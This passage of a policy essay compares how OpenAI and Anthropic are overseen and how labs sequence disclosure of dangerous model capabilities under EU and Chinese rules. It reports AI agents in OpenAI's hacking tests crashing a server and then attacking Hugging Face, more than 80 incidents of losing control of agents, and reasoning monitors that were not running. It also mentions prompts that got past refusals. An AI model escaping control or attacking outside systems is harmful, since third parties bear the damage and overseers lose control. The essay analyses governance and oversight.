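The company needs the Foundation's written approval for some major changes, including selling most of the business or rewriting its mission. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission. The memorandum doesn't give him a veto, but that is enough time to prepare a lawsuit. Neither side can end the agreement alone, so it is much firmer than the safety promises that OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten on their own.

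The memorandum also requires the company to publish the 2018 Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, even though Altman left the Charter out of his own principles in 2026.

The Foundation's board can, however, give up its Class N shares. The memorandum also gives it the "sole" power to appoint directors but not the sole power to remove them.

The rule that directors may consider only the mission could also be weaker than it sounds. Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability quoted in Fortune, thinks it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it. A director could sincerely argue that the quick release of a powerful model benefits humanity, and that argument would satisfy the rule.

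### Does the Foundation use its powers?

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of campaigners and lawyers, opposed OpenAI's restructuring from the start. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. In September 2026, the coalition reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments individually (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It judged OpenAI compliant with five and potentially in breach of three. For eight others, it could only presume compliance because so little was public.

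Their strongest evidence of a problem is the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's hacking tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack followed. The monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on those tests. The safety committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it had the authority to intervene. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

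The committee consists of part-time directors, and the coalition found no evidence that it has its own staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May, Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization". This is hard to reconcile with the conditions, which make checking the company's safety decisions the Foundation's main job apart from giving money away.

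The coalition also objects to who sits on the boards. Almost everyone on the Foundation's board is also on the company's, so the same people are supposed to run the company and supervise it. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published in October 2026, adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Brockman and two directors, Altman and D'Angelo, personally owned shares in Cerebras.

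OpenAI gives some say to its safety committee, whose chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the company's. He testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence of the committee's influence because he gave it under oath, and because slowing a release, unlike dismissing the chief executive, is something a committee can do without wrecking the company. The evidence is weaker because the public doesn't know which models he meant or what the committee was worried about.

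A few days after the coalition's report came out, Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had been working at CAISI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. The Foundation announced that he would attend the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Critics accept that his appointment met the condition about a second separate director, though nine of the 11 directors still sat on both boards.

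California's lawsuit over the attack names both the Foundation and the company as defendants. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. These steps make OpenAI more transparent, but they don't address the complaint that the Foundation's directors may not have known what was happening.

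The suit also raises doubts about the attorney general's own access to information. Under the memorandum, OpenAI is supposed to give his office timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. But Bonta says he didn't get the details even after issuing a subpoena. The lawsuit relies on other laws, so it may not test how far a court would enforce the memorandum.

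On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing findings. The assessments should let outsiders know far more than they do now, but would give them power only if a bad assessment could delay a model. That decision still seems to lie with OpenAI and its safety committee.

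### The missing annual report

The yearly public report could answer several of these questions. Delaware law requires public benefit corporations to report only every two years, and only to their shareholders, so the attorneys general obtained more than the law requires. OpenAI had published no report by early September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety*, a list of its safety news, included no report as of 9 November, two weeks after the restructuring's first anniversary, although OpenAI could have published one elsewhere on its site. The memorandum sets no exact date for the report, and OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of a full financial year.

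Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain what counts as a "safety and security" decision, because the committee's approval right covers only those decisions. It also wants to know when the committee has used its powers, how the committee learned of the summer's incidents, and whether the Foundation would keep control after OpenAI sells shares to the public, which could happen in 2027 or sooner. A report mostly about the Foundation's grants might satisfy the memorandum's wording without covering any of this.

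### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. The first five trustees were Jason Matheny, who runs RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who led global health organisations; Zach Robinson, who led an effective altruism charity; and Christiano, who now helps oversee OpenAI. Matheny and Christiano left within a year. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in January 2026.

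The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose some of Anthropic's directors, at first one in five and eventually a majority. It picked software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Anthropic must also tell the trust before making certain major changes to the company.

As far as Anthropic has disclosed, the trustees can't stop a release themselves. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, which they might not manage before the launch. Anthropic's safety framework required the board to consult the trust before making any changes, so the trustees should have had a chance to comment when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise about adequate safeguards. But they couldn't have blocked the change, and Anthropic seems not to have published their advice.

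Anthropic has described the trust agreement without publishing the full text. It said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and defended this as a safeguard because the arrangement was untested. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the labs, objected in 2024 that outsiders couldn't tell how large the majority had to be, or whether a few big investors could reach it. Without that information, outsiders can't judge how secure the trust's power is.

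| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors it can choose | All | A majority |
| Direct power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | None disclosed |
| Independence | Nine of 11 members also run the company's board | A separate group with no shares |
| Who picks its members | Its own board | The trustees |
| Public authority with a special role | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | None |
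| What is public | The memorandum, but not the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right | A summary |

OpenAI's overseers have stronger powers, but Anthropic's are more independent. Giving the powers of OpenAI's safety committee to people as independent as Anthropic's trustees would be better than either arrangement. But both bodies choose their own successors, so the public has no vote on who sits on them. The closest the public comes to such a vote is electing the two attorneys general.

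### Asking the public

Labs have also tried asking ordinary people how models should behave. Anthropic ran the most careful experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region, used an online tool called Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on other people's rules. They proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes.

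The researchers kept statements that had broad support across groups that otherwise tended to disagree. They removed duplicates and reworded the rest into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and correct its own answers in training. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people.

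They then trained one small model on each constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people rated them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. So public input can change how a model behaves without making it less useful. The experiment had much less effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights.

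In 2023, OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 113 countries, to design methods for gathering "democratic inputs" to AI. One team asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should answer people facing difficult choices, such as whether to have an abortion. Software helped participants describe the values behind their views, and they then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. About 89% thought the final result was fair, even if their value wasn't judged the wisest. OpenAI had told applicants that the experiments would not bind its decisions.

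In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers from a model, and compared their choices with the rules in its Model Spec. People mostly agreed with the rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others. This is probably the clearest case of public input changing the rules for a leading company's products, but OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which of the public's views to accept.

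OpenAI also convened a commission in April 2025 to gather views on its philanthropy, and later thanked the members for their independent findings. Helping to decide where grants go is worthwhile, but it doesn't give anyone a say in what OpenAI builds.

These exercises were genuine, and the risk of tokenism comes more from what labs choose to ask about. Labs have asked the public about tone, values and grants, but not about whether to train a much stronger model, how much risk of losing control is acceptable, or when to delay a launch. Those questions are harder to answer in a survey. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people spend several weekends hearing from experts before they vote, could handle them better, but no leading lab has agreed to follow an assembly's decision.

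### What would carry out the 2026 principle?

Altman wrote in April 2026 that labs alone should not make the key decisions about AI. Judging by OpenAI's later statements, he seems mainly to have had governments in mind. OpenAI based its June public policy agenda on the same principles, and it includes proposals on safety, young people and jobs, among other matters (OpenAI, 2026). In September, Altman asked the UN Security Council for global standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

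Legislation is in some respects the best way to give outsiders a say. Voters choose the people who write it, and it binds every lab, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. But OpenAI can't pass laws, and it lobbies over what they contain. International standards are further off, since any of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can block a resolution. For now, OpenAI makes the decisions itself, subject to its Foundation and existing law.

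The lab could share some of its decisions with outsiders without waiting for anyone else to act. For example, it could commit in advance, in its governing documents, to follow an outside panel's ruling on how much risk is acceptable in a release. That would give outsiders power over the decision, which none of the lab's surveys has done.

### The costs of outside power

Giving outsiders a veto slows a lab down, as Kolter's committee has shown. With rivals only months apart, a lab can lose its lead through a delay of a few weeks. That risk seems worth taking before a decision the lab can't reverse, such as publishing weights. But engineers shouldn't have to wait for a committee before shutting down a model that is attacking someone. A sensible veto would therefore let outsiders block the lab from starting or releasing something, but not from stopping it.

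Capture is a bigger problem, since overseers who depend on a lab may come to share its views. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that critics compare the OpenAI Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that is tied to a large drug company but has a fully independent board. OpenAI could move closer to that model by taking more Foundation directors off the company's board. Fixed terms and outside nominations would help at both labs, because a body that picks its own successors can drift towards the company's view without anyone noticing.

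Outsiders with real power over a lab's decisions also need secret information, and each extra person who has it could leak it. Kolter's position shows how a lab can manage this risk. He can attend all the company's board meetings and must receive whatever the board gets on AI safety, but he is only one person and has legal duties. A thousand survey participants can't see the details of an unreleased model's hacking skills, but they don't need those details to help decide how much danger the public should accept. A small independent committee could then apply that limit to the confidential facts.

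## Can one kind of openness undermine or replace another?

Suppose a lab plans to release a new model in six weeks. Its testers show the model some recent patches for a web browser. The model works out the flaws those patches fixed and builds exploits that work against anyone who hasn't updated. It also finds two unpatched flaws. Such a finding is realistic, since GLM-5.3 turned Firefox patches into working exploits in 2026.

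The lab now knows that the model can build exploits, how often it succeeds and what each attempt costs. It also has the exploits, details of the two unrepaired flaws, a record of the training that produced the skill, and a list of prompts that got past the model's refusals. An attacker could use the unrepaired flaws immediately but would get little from the success rate, so the lab can share different parts of the finding with different people.

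### Five things the lab could do

| Choice | Who learns what | Who can act | What an attacker gains | What the lab can reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release the weights | Anyone can discover the skill by running the model | Anyone with suitable machines, including the browser's developers | The skill itself, with nobody watching | Nothing |
| Publish the method | Other developers learn how to train the skill | Teams that can afford the training | Little at first, more once others copy it | Nothing, though copying takes time |
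| Describe the result in a system card | Everyone learns that the model can build exploits, and how well | Customers, journalists, companies that update slowly | A reason to target this model, and more if the card is detailed | The release, if the card comes out first |
| Report the details to a regulator | A few officials learn nearly everything | Officials can warn, question and sometimes give orders | Nothing, unless the report leaks | Every decision about the release |
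| Let an outside body decide | Its members learn what the lab shows them | Members can delay or refuse the release | Nothing, unless a member leaks | A refusal, but not an approval once the weights are out |

Releasing the weights gives everyone the model's hacking skill without necessarily telling them it exists. A company that downloads the model to summarise contracts has no reason to test it for hacking, but a criminal does. The skill may also depend on the lab's "harness", the software that lets a model run code and use files. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, thinks much of the danger lies in this software. Attackers and defenders would both have to build a harness as well.

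Open weights help some people whom the other choices leave out. Foerster says that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

A system card reaches the most people, but its value here depends on when the lab publishes it. If it comes out two weeks before release, a hospital can hurry its updates and critics can object while the lab can still change its mind. SB 53 only requires the lab to publish the card by release day, which would leave them no time to do either beforehand.

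An official who receives the lab's report can compare it with reports from other labs and may notice that several models have gained the same skill. An outside body's review depends on the information it receives. If its members see only a two-page summary written by the people who want to launch, their approval covers only what that summary says.

None of the five choices fixes the browser's two flaws, so the lab also has to report them privately to the browser's developers, as security researchers normally do.

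### Which should come first?

The lab should start with steps that leave its other choices open and finish with those it can't undo. A reasonable order would be:

1. On the first day, tell the browser's developers about the unrepaired flaws and limit which staff can use the model.
2. Within days, give the regulator the full test records.
3. Show the outside body the same records, and let it decide whether the lab may offer the model on its own servers.
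4. Publish the general result in a system card, then give access to vetted defenders before everyone else.
5. Publish details of the exploits once most users have the repairs.
6. Ask the outside body about the weights and the training method last, after testing what an attacker could make of the weights by fine-tuning them.

The regulator and the outside body make each other more useful. If the regulator already holds the original records, the lab can't easily show the outside body a more flattering version. The outside body can also stop a release in places where the regulator has no power to. The system card gives the public enough information to ask whether either of them did its job.

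The worst order is for the lab to release the weights and then report the danger it found to the regulator, which could by then do little except issue warnings. A vote by the outside body would be almost as useless if the lab had already promised customers a launch date and shown the body's members nothing.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted by Hall, doubts that restricting American developers would keep similar abilities from attackers, because capable models are already freely available elsewhere. His objection is fair when applied to withholding weights for years, because open models trail closed ones by only months, but it is weaker against a delay of a few weeks or months, which is often long enough to patch a browser.

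A lab could also use this sequence as an excuse to stop halfway, by repeatedly delaying the release of the weights for another review. The lab should set a date for each step in advance and let the outside body decide whether to postpone any step.

### When the forms conflict

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, which it could not have done if their weights had been open. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that by the end of the month the administration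 was controlling which companies could use them. On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had cleared the way for both to return.

If Anthropic had published the weights, the government could still have pressured American hosting companies, which would have affected many ordinary businesses but not people with their own copies. The European Commission's power to order a withdrawal also doesn't reach people with their own copies.

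Supporters of open weights can draw the opposite lesson from June. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate, while a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities. Whoever was right, a government with the power to withdraw dangerous models could also use it to withdraw a useful one for a bad reason, and open weights protect users from that. But the power to withdraw a model is most useful just after release, when people know least about what the model can do. This is another reason for the imaginary lab to release its weights last.

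Detailed disclosure conflicts with security, though often only temporarily. The lab can safely publish its success rate immediately, and it can describe the two flaws once users have the repairs. If the model runs only on the lab's own servers, the lab can block the prompts that got past the model's refusals and then publish them. But if the weights are public, those prompts will keep working on every old copy, so the lab has a reason to keep them secret indefinitely. Releasing the weights can therefore make it harder to be open about how the safeguards failed.

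Confidential reports to a regulator can leave the public knowing less than it would have without them. The lab may put a frank account in the report and a bland one in the system card, then tell journalists that the regulator has all the facts. Officials who have promised secrecy can't easily contradict the lab. An employee who might have gone to a newspaper may instead report the problem to the regulator, which may never make it public. The regulator could limit this harm by announcing that it had received a report about hacking and setting a date for publishing the details.

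### What the EU lets open developers skip

The EU AI Act accepts open-source release in place of some of the disclosure it normally requires. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documents for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, exempts developers of open-source models from the first two duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers outside the EU needn't appoint a representative there if their model qualifies.

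The exemption covers models under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute them. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. As the law firm Orrick noted in *The EU AI Act* (2024), the Act doesn't define "open-source", which left the Commission room to interpret it.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set out which licence terms stop a model from counting as open source. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists several, including a ban on commercial use, a ban on redistribution, a limit on the number of users, and a separate commercial licence for certain uses. Developers may still require credit, and they may forbid uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights if the ban is proportionate. The Open Source Initiative does not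 allow such bans.

The model must also be free in practice. Under the guidelines, a developer counts as charging for a model if it offers the model only on its own website and shows users paid advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data also counts as charging, unless the developer needs the data purely for security.

The Commission's test is also easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's because developers don't have to describe their training data in detail. The consultancy inno3, in *Open Source and AI*, calls the Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model. In *Recital 104*, reproduced by the European Commission, lawmakers acknowledged that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, so they kept the duties on copyright and the training summary for everyone.

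The exemption ends when a model has "systemic risk". The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model whose abilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. The developer then has the same duties as a closed lab. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the training threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

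A separate exemption covers AI systems, the finished products that people build around models. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) points out that this exemption doesn't cover systems the Act classes as high-risk, so an open licence wouldn't exempt a tool for screening job applicants, for example.

Ending the exemption at systemic risk is sensible, but the threshold could miss the imaginary lab's model. Suppose the lab trained it with fewer than 10^25 operations and released it under the Apache licence. The lab could then skip documenting how it tested the model and what the tests found, so it might never have to write down the exploit finding for the AI Office. It would have to cooperate if officials asked, but they might not know to ask. Officials could test the weights themselves, but they would need a reason to pick this model out of thousands.

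Training compute is also only a rough guide to a model's hacking skill. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at exploits by further training an existing base model. The guidelines do count further training, but a developer that distils a small model from a large one can leave out the compute used to train the large one. The Commission could still designate the small model, though a model that is excellent at exploits and ordinary at everything else might not match "the most advanced models". It would be better to end the exemption whenever the developer's own tests find a seriously dangerous skill.

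The Act also places no developer's duties on most people who alter a model. The exceptions are usually people whose changes use more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than that.

### China's exemption for technology that is already public

In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called both for open source and for keeping AI under control. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both but hadn't yet decided how to balance them. The export controls China proposed in October are an attempt to balance them.

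The announcement by China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), covers 23 AI technologies but excludes any that have already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. In a question-and-answer text from CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry explained that the plan would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI technology that helps find software flaws. Companies that want to open-source AI technology would get licences almost automatically.

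It makes sense to exempt what is already public, because an export licence can't stop foreigners from using something they have already downloaded. But the exemption also rewards labs for publishing quickly. If the imaginary lab were Chinese, it could escape the controls by publishing its model before they took effect, even though the model's skill at building exploits is exactly what worries the ministry.

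China has partly dealt with this by requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way, until the final rules take effect. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, both companies had registered and obtained the right to open-source their technology. It is unclear whether officials examined the models' hacking skills first.

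The draft rule makes more sense as support for open-source developers than as a way to prevent misuse. A company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or API without an export licence, and could publish the model worldwide with a nearly automatic one. But it might need an ordinary licence to install the same model privately at one foreign bank, although this would put far fewer copies in the wrong hands than publishing it would.

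Other parts of the draft depend on facts that open weights don't reveal. According to ChinaTechNews, the rules would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Nobody can reliably tell from the weights whether a model was trained on either kind, so officials would still need the developer's records.

### Do these rules reward a loose label?

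Before the EU published its guidelines, researchers had good reason to worry about this. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) treats the exemption as a bargain in which developers get lighter duties in exchange for contributing something valuable to everyone. A company could cheat by calling its model open source while withholding parts of the technology or documents, or using a restrictive licence. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) warned that a strict definition would exclude most open-weight models, while a loose one could let dangerous models escape scrutiny.

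Under the guidelines, putting "open" in a product's name, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open, isn't enough to get the exemption. The companies with the strongest models also gain the least from calling them open, because the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk.

A developer can also follow the rules honestly and still reveal very little. It can publish weights under a fully compliant licence, add instructions for running them, and disclose nothing about its tests. The law lets developers release weights in place of documents about training and testing, but weights don't contain that information. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released weights in 2025, yet their average score in the transparency index was only about 30 out of 100. The exemption is easier to justify for volunteers and universities, who may have no staff to write compliance documents, than for large companies.

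China's draft seems to depend less on the label. Someone who can download a model can use it in ways its licence forbids, so it makes sense for export controls to depend on whether the technology is public. But publishing a model's weights doesn't make its training method public. If officials treated the whole technology as public because the weights were, a lab could exempt its unpublished methods from the controls by publishing the weights.

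### Does one form excuse the lack of another?

Critics say labs respond to questions about one kind of openness by pointing to another kind that they already offer. OpenAI answered Musk's complaint about closed technology by describing how many people used its free product. When California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, the company's spokesman pointed to the reports it had published. xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025 but went to court that December to keep its training data secret.

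The charge of open-washing is hard to judge in general because, as Paris and colleagues note, the lack of an agreed definition makes real cases harder to identify. Software developers make a similar distinction by calling a program "source available" if anyone can read its code but its license doesn't grant all the freedoms of open source. "Open weights" could make the same distinction for models, if companies used it consistently instead of "open source".

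A lab's substitute for a missing kind of openness is easier to judge by asking whether it achieves what the missing kind would have. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders can't examine the model freely. It lets government testers and METR examine the model, which replaces part of that scrutiny, though on terms Anthropic has agreed to. Meta's weights can't replace an explanation of why Meta judged a model safe to release. Reports about OpenAI's models don't show whether the directors of the OpenAI Foundation can control the company.

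Labs don't owe the public every form of openness. No lab could provide all of them in full, because once everyone has a permanent copy of a model, a regulator can't withdraw it. A university that trains a small translation model has little to report to a regulator, and a lab that fears its model will help criminals has a good reason to keep the weights private. A lab can honestly choose one form of openness as long as it says plainly which one it has chosen.

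But a lab does owe what it has promised and what the law requires. It also has some duty to people who never chose to use its product. In the example, the browser's users didn't agree to bear the risk of the new model. They have no claim to the weights or the training method, but they have a strong claim to have the lab warn the browser's developers, give the facts to someone with the power to act, and not hide the general danger from the public.

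Labs that can choose how to be open will tend to choose the kind of openness that costs them least. Meta gave away weights when it didn't sell models, while Anthropic, which does sell them, publishes long system cards. The weights and the system cards have both been useful to outsiders, but neither company had much commercial reason to offer what the other did. This is a good argument for having lawmakers set a minimum level of openness.
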